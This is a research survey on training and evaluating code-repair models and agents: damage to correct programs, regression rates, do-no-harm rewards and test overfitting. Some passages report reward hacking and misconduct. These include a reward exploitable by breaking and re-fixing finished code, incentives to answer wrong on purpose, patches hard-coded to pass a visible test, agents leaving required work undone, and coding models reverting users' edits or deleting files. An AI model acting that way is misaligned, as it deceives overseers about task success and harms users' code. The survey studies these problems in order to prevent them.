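Evidence from Xu and colleagues supports this, since their pass-rate reward favoured inaction even though it had no edit penalty. Under CodeLift, which also ignores edit size but weights the tests differently, 81.6% of the positive advantage went to patches that made progress. The average loss for net damage was only 1.08 times the average gain for net progress, a far lower ratio than under the pass rate. Changing how the tests counted therefore removed most of the bias towards inaction. Neither team varied both the edit penalty and the credit for old tests in one experiment,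 so it is uncertain how much each contributed to CROCODIL's unchanged answers.

A reward can protect old tests without giving a model credit for leaving the code unchanged. Ma and colleagues score gains minus losses, with 0 for a patch that changes nothing, −0.25 for a patch that cannot be applied and −0.5 for an agent that submits no patch, so declining the task is the worst possible answer. If CROCODIL replaced its partial credit with this kind of scoring, unchanged code would earn nothing, and the size factor could still favour the smaller of two successful edits.

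The trained model tended to leave functions unchanged when they were harder to change correctly. On the tasks where it changed nothing, the untrained model had passed an average of about 13% of the tests, compared with 23% on the other tasks. This resembles the third sense of edit conservatism, not editing when unsure. But every task in this evaluation needed a change, so every unchanged answer was a failure. Leaving code unchanged could be useful where the code may already be correct, since *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) reports that attempted fixes broke correct programs at least as often as they repaired faulty ones.

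## Repair without a failing test: when models edit correct programs

Every task in CROCODIL needed a change, but a model that reviews code often has no failing test and cannot be sure there is a bug. If the program is already correct, an edit cannot fix anything and may break something.

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) measured how often models do such damage. They took 40 C++ programs that people had submitted for each of 20 programming contest problems, some correct and some not. They asked two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to find and fix bugs in each program, then repeated the request on each new version. The prompt contained the program and a warning that it might or might not have bugs. It gave no problem description, test results or record of earlier rounds, so the models had to guess from the code what the program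 was for. The researchers used hidden tests, an average of 23 per problem, to decide which versions were correct.

### Repair and damage rates

The repair rate is the chance that one round turns an incorrect program into a correct one, and the damage rate is the chance of the reverse. The researchers tried two edit formats. In one, the model rewrote the whole file. In the other, it fixed only the most important bug by quoting a passage and giving its replacement.

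The table shows the rates when the models always chose the most probable next token. Each row covers every round of the runs that began with correct or incorrect programs. The last column is calculated from the two rates.

| Model | Edit format | Programs at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate | Implied long-run share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Small edits | Correct | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17% |
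| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Small edits | Incorrect | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole file | Correct | 0.040 | 0.165 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole file | Incorrect | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Small edits | Correct | 0.041 | 0.424 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Small edits | Incorrect | 0.004 | 0.440 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole file | Correct | 0.016 | 0.099 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole file | Incorrect | 0.019 | 0.063 | 23% |

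To see where repeated editing leads, let *s* be the share of programs that are correct, α the repair rate and β the damage rate. After one more round, the share is

$$s' = (1-\beta)\,s + \alpha\,(1-s)$$

It stops changing when the programs that break in each round balance those that the model repairs, which happens at

$$s^* = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

For the first row, this is 0.062 / 0.355, or about 17%. If all the programs were correct at first, 71% would be correct after one round, 52% after two and 27% after five. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula for models that revise their own answers. They estimated the two rates from one round, and the resulting curves closely matched measured accuracy over five rounds.

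The formula assumes that the rates stay constant from round to round. If they did, the long-run result would not depend on the starting programs, but for Gemini's whole-file edits the two starting points imply 20% and 58%. The 17% therefore illustrates how damage accumulates but is not a forecast. The rates probably differ partly because some programs are much easier to repair than others. A bug that the model has just introduced may be easier to undo than one that a contestant missed.

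Small edits did more damage than whole-file rewrites in every pair of rows. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting the whole file can keep the logic consistent, whereas a small edit may need a second edit elsewhere to compensate. When the models instead sampled their answers with some randomness for 100 rounds, repairs became rarer, and the damage rate fell below 2% for whole-file edits but stayed between 19% and 39% for small edits.

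### Repeated edits and a direction inside the model

In many runs, the model never accepted a version and kept making and undoing the same changes. In one program, Gemini replaced `l - k + 1` with `l - k` in one round and changed it back in the next. Each edit contradicted the explanation just before it, which supported adding 1 in the first case and opposed it in the second.

Small edits produced more and longer cycles than whole-file edits. Some cycles alternated between correct and incorrect versions, so whether the user ended up with a working program depended on when the loop stopped. The models could not see earlier rounds, and a record of past edits might have prevented some of the cycles.

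The researchers also looked for a signal inside Qwen2.5-7B that controls editing. They asked the model whether each program had a bug and kept the programs for which it was at least 90% confident in its answer. They averaged the model's activations separately over the programs it labelled buggy and those it labelled correct, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activations. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this direction while the model writes is called steering.

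Steering against this direction stopped the edits. Every correct program stayed correct, and the model fixed none of the incorrect ones. In a small demonstration, the unsteered model corrected the typo in a program that printed "Hello, Word!", but the steered model called the program correct. Steering the other way led to slightly more rounds of editing, and the model often tried to replace code that was not in the file. The direction reflects the model's assessment of a program, which is often wrong, so steering against it suppresses both good and bad edits.

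### Bug reports that someone has already resolved

Agents that can run code also edit correct programs. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) applied the developers' fixes for 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified, then gave agents the original bug reports. The agents could add tests or comments, but the code itself needed no changes. Across five models, the agents made unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The paper does not report how many of these changes broke a test.

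They also tried 150 issues where a weaker model had applied an incorrect fix, so the code still needed work. The table shows how often two agents left the code unchanged under different instructions.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6, correct fix | Sonnet 4.6, incorrect fix | GPT-5.4 mini, correct fix | GPT-5.4 mini, incorrect fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% | 60.5% | 77.3% |
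| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | – | 36.5% | – |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | – | 47.5% | – |
| Reproduce it, then fix it or make no changes | 80.5% | 81.3% | 88.5% | 93.6% |

With only the bug report, both agents left incorrect fixes alone more often than correct ones. The two sets of issues are not identical, but the agents were poor at telling a finished repair from an unfinished one. Permission to leave the code unchanged made them do so more often in both cases, much as steering did in Qwen.

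Agents sometimes edited the code even after recognising that the bug was gone. When told to reproduce and fix the issue, Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged that the bug was gone in 79.5% of its attempts but left the code alone in 65.5%. When also told that it could leave the code unchanged, it acknowledged this in 81.0% and left the code alone in 80.5%. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason had no significant effect. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the unnecessary edits come from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change.

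### When attempting a repair is worth the risk

A reward can make unnecessary edits costly. Suppose a model earns +1 for fixing a faulty program, −*L* for breaking a correct one, and 0 for changing nothing or for an edit that makes no difference. If an attempt has a chance *f* of fixing the program and a chance *d* of damaging it, its expected reward is *f* − *Ld*. Attempting a repair is better than doing nothing only if

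$$f > L\,d$$

With *L* = 0, an attempt can never earn less than no change, as under FixAudit's first-round reward.

The right value of *L* depends on how much worse a broken program is than an unfixed one, and how often an edit helps depends on how many programs are faulty. For example, if Gemini's rates in the first row of the table are the chances for one attempt and half of the programs are faulty, *f* is about 0.031 and *d* about 0.147, so leaving every program alone is better for any *L* above 0.21. If nine in ten are faulty, leaving them all alone is better only when *L* exceeds 1.9. A model that can tell which programs are probably faulty can do better than one that edits all of them or none.

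An ordinary all-tests reward discourages models from breaking correct programs without needing a negative reward. A correct program earns 1 if left unchanged and 0 if the model breaks it. Breaking a correct program therefore loses as much reward as fixing a faulty one gains, which is equivalent to *L* = 1. FixAudit's second-round reward likewise gives 1 for returning a correct program unchanged. Most repair training lacks this incentive because every program it uses has a bug.

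When standard GRPO normalises rewards within a group of answers about one correct program, *L* cancels out, because the only possible rewards are 0 and −*L*. The same happened to the weight of PRepair's edit penalty when every repair was correct. The share of correct programs in the training data therefore affects the balance more than *L* does. *L* still matters when a program only partly works, because one group can then contain fixes, damage and unchanged answers.

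In a close parallel, *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gave models that could answer "I don't know" a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 91% for λ = 10. The repair condition reduces to the same threshold if every failed attempt does damage.

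A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model when to abstain, but a large one can stop it from answering at all. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on logic puzzles with different penalties (λ). Without a penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong and it almost never abstained. With λ = 1, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles at one point in training before returning to about 10%. With λ = 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

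### SCoRe: rewarding a change from wrong to right

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) described SCoRe, an early method that acted on both rates. The model answers a problem, and a second prompt then tells it that there might be an error and asks it to correct any it finds. It receives no test results, so it has to judge for itself whether its first answer was right.

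If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a correct first and second answer and 0 otherwise, the reward for the second answer is

$$r_2 + 10\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −10 |

Compared with keeping the first answer, correcting a wrong one gains 11 and breaking a correct one loses 11. SCoRe is therefore another case of *L* = 1, despite the large penalty. The bonus makes both the gain and the loss 11 times as large as under the plain reward, but it does not make the model more cautious on balance. It could also have encouraged the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose and then correct it, so Kumar and colleagues applied it only to the second answer.

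Their main difficulty was that the model edited too little. When they trained it with the plain reward, it learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it. This is easier to learn than correcting mistakes and works just as well on the training problems. They therefore added a first stage of training that improved the second answer while keeping the first close to the original model's, so that there were still mistakes to correct.

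They tested a maths model on MATH and a coding model on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The repair and damage rates below follow from their published figures.

| Test and model | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
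| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

On MATH, the untrained model became less accurate when asked to check its work, because it spoiled almost a third of its correct answers. SCoRe nearly eliminated this damage and also raised the repair rate. On code, most of SCoRe's gain came from more repairs. When SCoRe was trained without the bonus, the improvement from the first answer to the second on MATH fell from 4.4 points to 2.6. Kumar and colleagues do not give damage rates for that version, so we can't tell how much of the reduction in damage came from the bonus.

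SCoRe's results also show a limit of the long-run formula, which assumes constant rates. Correcting 14.5% of wrong answers and breaking 2.3% of correct ones at every revision would eventually bring accuracy on MATH to 86%, but accuracy rose only slightly after the second answer and then levelled off. The problems still wrong after one correction are probably those the model cannot solve. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025), which models repeated revision with the same two rates, proposes training objectives that directly raise the first and lower the second.

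### Rewarding a model for stopping

Another reward deals with what happens after a successful repair. In *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025) trained models to repair short Python programs through a simple text editor. In each turn, the model issues one command, such as replacing a line, and the editor runs the tests and shows the result. The model has ten turns and ends the session with an exit command.

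The model earns +1 when a turn takes the program from failing at least one test to passing all of them. It loses 0.5 for a malformed command, and another 0.5 if it does anything other than exit when the program passes every test. The reward therefore penalises even harmless edits to a finished program.

The published rule lets a model gain reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing a finished program. The model loses 0.5 for not exiting when it breaks the program but earns another +1 when it repairs it, so each cycle yields a net 0.5, while exiting yields nothing more. Rainone and colleagues do not report that any model did this. They also tried two other rewards, one of which scored the change in the share of tests passed. That reward would have removed the incentive, because breaking a test cancelled the gain from fixing it, but it gave the worst results of the three.

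After training, a one-billion-parameter model using the editor repaired 7.8% of the test programs, compared with 1.3% when the original model wrote repairs directly. The rate rose from 6.9% to 13.8% for a three-billion-parameter model but fell from 33.4% to 21.7% for an eight-billion-parameter model. Rainone and colleagues did not test the reward without the stopping penalty or measure how often models kept editing. The task is easier than judging an unfamiliar program because the model can see that all the tests pass and every session starts with a faulty program.

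### Training on programs that are already correct

The simplest way to teach a model to leave correct programs alone is to include some in its training. Kumar and colleagues tried the same idea on maths problems, using supervised fine-tuning on the MATH dataset. Training only on successful corrections raised the share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one from 15.8% to 19.6%. When they added examples in which both answers were right, that share fell to 2.2%, but the share of successful corrections also fell, from 5.4% to 2.6%. When they added such examples to a different set of corrections, the model never changed a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one.

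Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how models decide whether a program needs repair. They trained models by reinforcement learning on short Python functions, half of them correct and half with one inserted bug. The model either declares a function correct or calls it buggy and supplies an input meant to make it fail. It earns *r* if the function fails on that input and 0 otherwise, while declaring the function correct always earns *b*. The reward does not check whether a function declared correct really is, because in practice tests can miss bugs.

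If the model finds a valid input with probability *p* when it tries on a buggy function, looking for the bug has a higher expected reward than declaring the function correct whenever *pr* is greater than *b*. One run trained the model without correct functions, with *pr* at 1.25 times *b*. The model recognised 80% of correct functions as correct before this training, but called all of them buggy after 30 steps.

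This supports Gloaguen and colleagues' suspicion about training sets in which every program needs a change, but it comes from a single run of a three-billion-parameter model that judged programs without editing them. Zhan and colleagues saw a much weaker effect when a model repaired programs. Training on faulty programs made it somewhat less likely to leave correct ones untouched. They used an all-tests reward, which did not penalise a false alarm if the resulting edit was harmless.

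Including correct functions in training was not enough when the reward for finding bugs was too high. With *pr* at twice *b*, two models recognised 79% and 78% of correct functions after 100 steps, about as many as before training. At three times *b*, they recognised only 45% and 52%. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that updates on buggy functions make the model more inclined to call any function buggy, and above a certain reward this outweighs what it learns from the correct ones. Models can also make the opposite error, as CROCODIL's model did when it left functions unchanged that needed editing.

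## How often coding agents break passing tests, and the cost of preventing it

Researchers commonly train repository agents with rewards that give zero for any regression, but the leading coding agents of 2026 still break passing tests. Regression rates can be reported as a share of tests, patches, failed attempts or whole projects, and the same agent can have a low rate by one of these measures and a high rate by another.

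### Shares of tests, patches and failures

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested seven agents on 199 tasks in Scorch, a compiler-based library for numerical computing. Nearly all the tasks require adding a new feature. An agent passes a task only if every existing test and every test it wrote passes. Much of the compiler's code serves many operations, so one mistake can make many existing tests fail.

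The last column below follows from the published counts.

| Model | Tasks passed | Patches that broke an existing test | Failed attempts that broke an existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 16.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 23.6% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7% | 27.1% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 36.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 36.2% | 28.1% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7% | 44.7% | 65.4% |
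| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 22.1% | 45.2% | 58.1% |

Depending on the model, between 44% and 65% of failed attempts broke existing tests. GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest share, but it failed so often that it broke existing tests on 28.1% of all tasks. Opus 4.7 had a slightly higher share but failed much less often, so it broke existing tests on only 16.1% of tasks. GPT-5.4 passed more tasks than GPT-5.3-Codex but also broke existing tests more often, so a more capable model does not always cause fewer regressions.

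Every task description told the agent not to run the test suite, but some agents ran it anyway. Agents allowed to run the tests might have broken fewer of them, but Yan and Kjolstad found almost no relation between running tests and passing the task. For six of the seven agents, failed patches were larger than successful ones. GPT-5.3-Codex's failed patches changed a median of 758 lines, compared with 485 for its successful ones, although harder tasks may need larger patches.

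In *WideSWE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven combinations of a model and an agent program on 120 tasks that each require changes to two or three repositories. After the agents' changes, between 92.8% and 98.8% of previously passing tests still passed. The share of repositories in which all of these tests still passed was lower, between 84.2% and 95.9%.

A low failure rate per test can mean a high failure rate per patch. If each of *n* tests has the same chance ε of breaking, independently of the others, the chance that a patch breaks at least one is

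$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The median SWE-bench task has 51 tests that passed before the patch. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of breaking each one, about 40% of its patches will break at least one test. Under a do-no-harm gate, the agent could lose its reward on those patches, even though it keeps 99% of the tests passing on average.

Tests often break together, because one faulty function can fail dozens of them. GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's Codex broke 1.2% of the tests in WideSWE. If tests broke independently, that rate would damage roughly two thirds of the repositories, but only 9% had a broken test. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code also damaged 9% of the repositories, but it broke six times as many tests. A do-no-harm gate would penalise the two agents' damage equally, while a pass-rate reward would penalise Opus 5 much more.

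Gemini 3.8 Flash caused damage in the fewest repositories, but it completed only 10.8% of the tasks. In more than half of its failures, it identified a necessary change but didn't make it. An agent can avoid breaking tests by leaving the work undone, as with CROCODIL's unchanged functions.

### Damage over twenty requests

Rare damage accumulates when an agent keeps working on the same project. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, reconstructed from the histories of 140 Python projects. The model starts a new conversation for each request and works on the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests check its work on every request, but the model never sees the results.

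In their first attempts at the chains, the models broke a previously passing test on 1,403 of 55,545 requests, or about 2.5%. If such breaks were independent, 40% of chains would contain at least one. The measured average was 35%, with models ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 44% for Kimi K3.

Cuadron and Gupta also had a language model label the cause of each failed request. It labelled between 37% and 55% of each model's first failures as regressions. These percentages are shares of the chains in which something went wrong, not of all requests. The labels are also uncertain, since two judge models agreed on only 55% of an earlier sample. Test results alone give similar figures. The first failure was a broken test in 31% to 45% of the chains with a failure, and in another 4% to 8% it was a request that both broke a test and failed its own.

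Agents mostly broke their own earlier work. Of 1,251 labelled regressions in which a previously passing test failed, 1,111 broke tests for an earlier request in the same chain. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to make a set of Python decorators stackable. It searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve and found that the latest commit had only just added the decorators. It concluded that nothing depended on their current design and changed it. That commit was its own answer to an earlier request, and two of that request's tests then failed.

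These tests were hidden, so the agents could not run them. The agents ran other tests before 97% of submissions, but this gave little protection. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

In 1,153 (82%) of the 1,403 requests where the agent broke a passing test, its code passed every test for the new request. A do-no-harm gate would catch these breakages if its list of tests included those for earlier requests.

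When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents that a request had failed and let them try once more, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59% on average, but the share with a regression also rose, by 3 to 9 points depending on the model. Across models, however, those that broke the fewest tests completed the most chains, partly because a chain with a test still failing at the end does not count as complete.

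### TDAD: telling an agent which tests to run

Running every test in a large repository can take too long, and running only the tests near a change can miss code that depends on it indirectly. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, built a tool that tells an agent which tests its changes could affect. The tool parses a Python repository and records which functions call one another and which files import one another. It then links tests to code, mainly by name, so that `test_dates.py` belongs to `dates.py`. Each test gets a score for how closely it is connected to the changed code:

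$$\text{score} = 0.7\,w + 0.3\,c$$

Here *w* is a weight for the kind of connection and *c* is the tool's confidence in the link. A test that directly exercises the changed code has *w* = 0.95 and *c* = 1, so it scores 0.97. A test that reaches the code through a chain of up to three calls scores 0.66, and one connected only by an import scores 0.49. The tool selects up to 50 tests by default. The agent gets a text file that links code to tests, with short instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

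Alonso and colleagues tried this on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had compressed to run on consumer hardware. They compared the default prompt with one that added instructions to write tests before code and one that combined a test-first approach with the test map.

| | Default prompt | Test-first instructions | Test-first with test map |
|---|---|---|---|
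| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Issues with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Previously passing tests checked | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Of these, tests that failed | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Failure rate per test | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Patches that broke every test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

With the test map, the agent broke 72% fewer passing tests. It also resolved two fewer issues and submitted no patch for 26 issues, up from 14.

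Test-first instructions without the map caused the agent to break more passing tests. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions took up space that a small model needed for the code itself. They also say the agent attempted more ambitious changes, across more files, without knowing which tests were at risk. Four issues account for 683 of the 799 failures. On two of those issues, the agent with the default prompt had submitted nothing.

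### Fewer patches or less damage

Some of the improvement could come from submitting fewer patches, because an empty patch cannot break anything and Alonso and colleagues leave empty patches out of their regression figures. The default agent broke an average of 6.5 tests per patch. At that rate, 74 patches would have broken about 484 tests, so the drop in the number of patches would explain 78 of the 407 avoided failures, or about a fifth.

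Two issues in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, account for 390 of the 407 test failures avoided with the map. On one, the default agent broke all 322 previously passing tests, while the agent with the map broke 12. On the other, the default agent broke all 80, and the agent with the map submitted no patch. Without these two issues, the failure rates would be 1.81% for the default agent and 1.74% with the map.

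The number of harmful patches hardly changed, but their share of submitted patches rose, which Alonso and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of patches. They prefer the rate per test because it reflects severity, and breaking 322 tests is indeed worse than breaking one. But a few disastrous patches can dominate that rate, and the experiment had only 100 issues and no significance tests. The map may have prevented a disaster, but the experiment doesn't show that it made harmful patches less common.

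Alonso and colleagues regard the additional empty patches as useful caution, saying that the agent held back when the map showed a high risk. They add that the patches it submitted were no less likely to resolve the issue, with 29 successes out of 74 compared with 31 out of 86. But the agent with test-first instructions and no map left almost as many issues (25) without a patch, so the map's warnings are not a convincing explanation for the empty patches.

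A smaller trial had the opposite result. With a different model and agent program on 25 issues, the map raised the number of patches from 10 to 17 and the number of resolved issues from 6 to 8. The agent broke no passing tests with or without the map. Alonso and colleagues think the map helped this agent find its way around the code.

Whether the trade was worthwhile in the main experiment depends on how the regression rate is measured. Alonso and colleagues propose subtracting α times the regression rate from the resolution rate, with α above 1 because a regression is worse than a missed fix. If the regression rate is measured per test, the version with the map scores higher whenever α is above 0.47. If it is measured as the share of issues on which the agent broke something, α must be above 2 for that version to score higher, because this share fell only from 26% to 25%.

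In all three versions, no patch that resolved an issue broke a passing test. A reward based only on the target tests would already have given every harmful patch zero, so adding a do-no-harm gate would have changed nothing. A gate would have mattered in BOBA, where most of the harmful changes did what the new request asked.

### A reward for preserving a user's edits

A reward can also protect existing work without running tests. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that coding model, OpenAI reports that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning, who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes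 the same training.

This is a do-no-harm reward that protects the user's changes instead of previously passing tests. It can protect work that no test covers, such as a comment or a half-finished function. But it protects the user's edits whether or not they are right, and it does not limit how much other code the model changes or breaks. A model that did nothing would never revert an edit, so this reward must be paired with one for completing the task. OpenAI does not explain how it combines the two.

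OpenAI also built an evaluation of how well its models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. According to a copy of the results published by OwnYourAI, the score was 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The reward may have contributed to this rise, but OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without it, and the models differ in many other ways. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line program telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

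The rate of destructive behaviour in OpenAI's internal simulations rose from 0.003% for GPT-5.5 to 0.019% for GPT-5.6, according to figures from the GPT-5.6 system card quoted in Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026). OpenAI attributed the rise partly to GPT-5.6's tendency to treat an action as allowed unless the user had clearly prohibited it. A reward for keeping a user's edits covers only one kind of damage, so a model with this tendency could still delete files that the user had not touched during the task.

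## Whether language-model patches overfit to the tests they are given

A do-no-harm gate protects only the behaviour that its tests check. Smith and colleagues showed in 2015 that search-based tools often produced patches that passed one set of tests and failed another. A language model also reads the issue and the surrounding code, so its patches might be more likely to pass tests it has not seen. Ahmed, Shinnar and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, measured how often language-model patches pass such tests.

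### One visible test and many hidden ones

One study used 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified and two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, without further training them. For each issue, the repair pipeline Agentless wrote a patch, and a separate system, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the issue text. This generated test was visible, while the benchmark's own target tests and previously passing tests stayed hidden.

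They count a patch as overfitting if it passes the visible test but fails a hidden one. The rates below are shares of the patches that made the failing visible test pass.

| Model | Stage | Passed the visible test | Of these, failed a hidden test | Overfitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First patch | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After refinement | 251 | 64 | 25.5% |
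| GPT-4o | First patch | 176 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | After refinement | 198 | 71 | 35.9% |

The first-patch rates show how often patches that pass a single generated test fail the benchmark's hidden tests. They do not show models writing code to fit the visible test, because Agentless wrote those patches without it. Passing the visible test was still a good sign, since about 78% of Claude's patches that passed it also passed the hidden tests, whereas only about half of all Agentless patches with that model resolve their issue.

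Refinement is a more direct test of overfitting. When a patch failed the visible test, the model received the test, the logs from running it on the old and new code, and the functions the patch had changed. It could then revise the code or the test for up to 15 rounds. Claude got the test to pass in 22 of 220 such cases, usually by changing only the code. Of these 22 patches, 15 failed a hidden test (14 in the paper's text), as did 13 of GPT-4o's 22. Patches that the models revised until they passed were two to three times as likely to overfit as patches that passed at once. Some of that difference is probably because the revised patches were for harder issues, on which the first attempt had failed.

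One Astropy issue was about double quotes turning into single quotes. The refined patch called a text-replacement function three times in a row to produce the output the visible test required.

Ahmed and colleagues tried withholding the visible test from the models during refinement, and then withholding the extra diagnostic information as well. Without the visible test, 18 of Claude's patches passed it instead of 22, and 72% of those 18 still failed a hidden test. Without the diagnostic information as well, 14 passed, and 57% of those failed a hidden test. GPT-4o's overfitting rate rose from 59% to about 70% in both versions. The samples are small, but withholding the test did not reliably reduce overfitting. The models still received the pass or fail result and could revise their code until the test passed.

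Refinement also broke two patches that had passed the hidden tests. Seven of Claude's 22 refined patches passed those tests, but one of the seven had already passed before refinement, so the net gain was four issues.

The last experiment comes closest to measuring what a do-no-harm gate would catch. Ahmed and colleagues showed the models the benchmark's real target tests and hid only the previously passing ones. Of 223 Claude patches that passed the target tests, 13 (5.8%) broke a hidden test, as did 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11.3%). A reward based on the target tests alone would have counted all of these patches as successes. The rates are much lower than when the models were given a generated test, so most of the earlier failures were probably patches that did not fully resolve the issue.

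### Accepted patches examined again

The benchmark's own tests can also be too weak. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 patches by three agents, all accepted by SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers edited along with their fix. When the researchers ran every test file in the repository, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' fix passes. One patch changed how Django encodes session data in an older format in a way that did not work with the existing decoding function.

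The researchers then built PatchDiff, which prompts a language model to write tests that pass on one patch and fail on the other. They found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the developers' fix, including 215 that the developers' tests had missed. A difference is not always a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand.

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Regression | 11 |
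| Incomplete fix | 6 |
| Unrelated change in behaviour | 3 |
| Clear coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

Regressions were the largest group among the 22 wrong patches. One came from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation turned off, creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This fixed the error for ordinary points but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates, which SymPy should reject.

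Running all the developers' tests would have caught 11 of the 22 wrong patches. A gate that runs a repository's whole test suite, instead of a few test files, would therefore catch noticeably more wrong patches without requiring new tests.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to add tests and found 36 SWE-bench tasks whose original tests were too weak, including 26 in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, a function in the plotting library seaborn had to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test used data with values missing from both variables, so it did not catch one agent's incomplete fix, which raised an error when only one variable had a missing value.

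Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, deliberately wrote plausible but wrong patches, looked for those that passed the existing tests, and generated new tests to reject them. With the new tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, examined a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. For each accepted patch, a language model searched for a test that the developers' fix passes and the model's patch fails. Patches survived this search on 58.2% of the tasks.

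| Study | Accepted patches examined | Check | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 877 | All the developers' tests | 68 (7.8%) |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 877 | Any difference PatchDiff could find | 260 (29.6%) |
| *UTBoost* | 584, on the 26 weak Verified tasks | Added tests | 92 (15.7%) |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 | Added tests | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| *SWE-Proof* | 425 | Any difference an auditor could find | 134 (31.5%) |

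The overfitting rates depend on how the patches were checked as well as on the agent, so they do not show whether newer models overfit more. The highest rates come from searches for any difference from the developers' fix, but these searches also flag the most cases where it is unclear whether the patch overfits.

Few of these studies separate regressions from incomplete fixes. *SWE-ABS* manually classed 47 of 100 rejected patches as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, with no category for regressions. It suggests that training on test results encourages shallow fixes, but it did not compare models trained in different ways. In an earlier manual check, *SWE-Bench+* (2024) classed 12.5% of one GPT-4 agent's accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified as incorrect and another 9.8% as incomplete.

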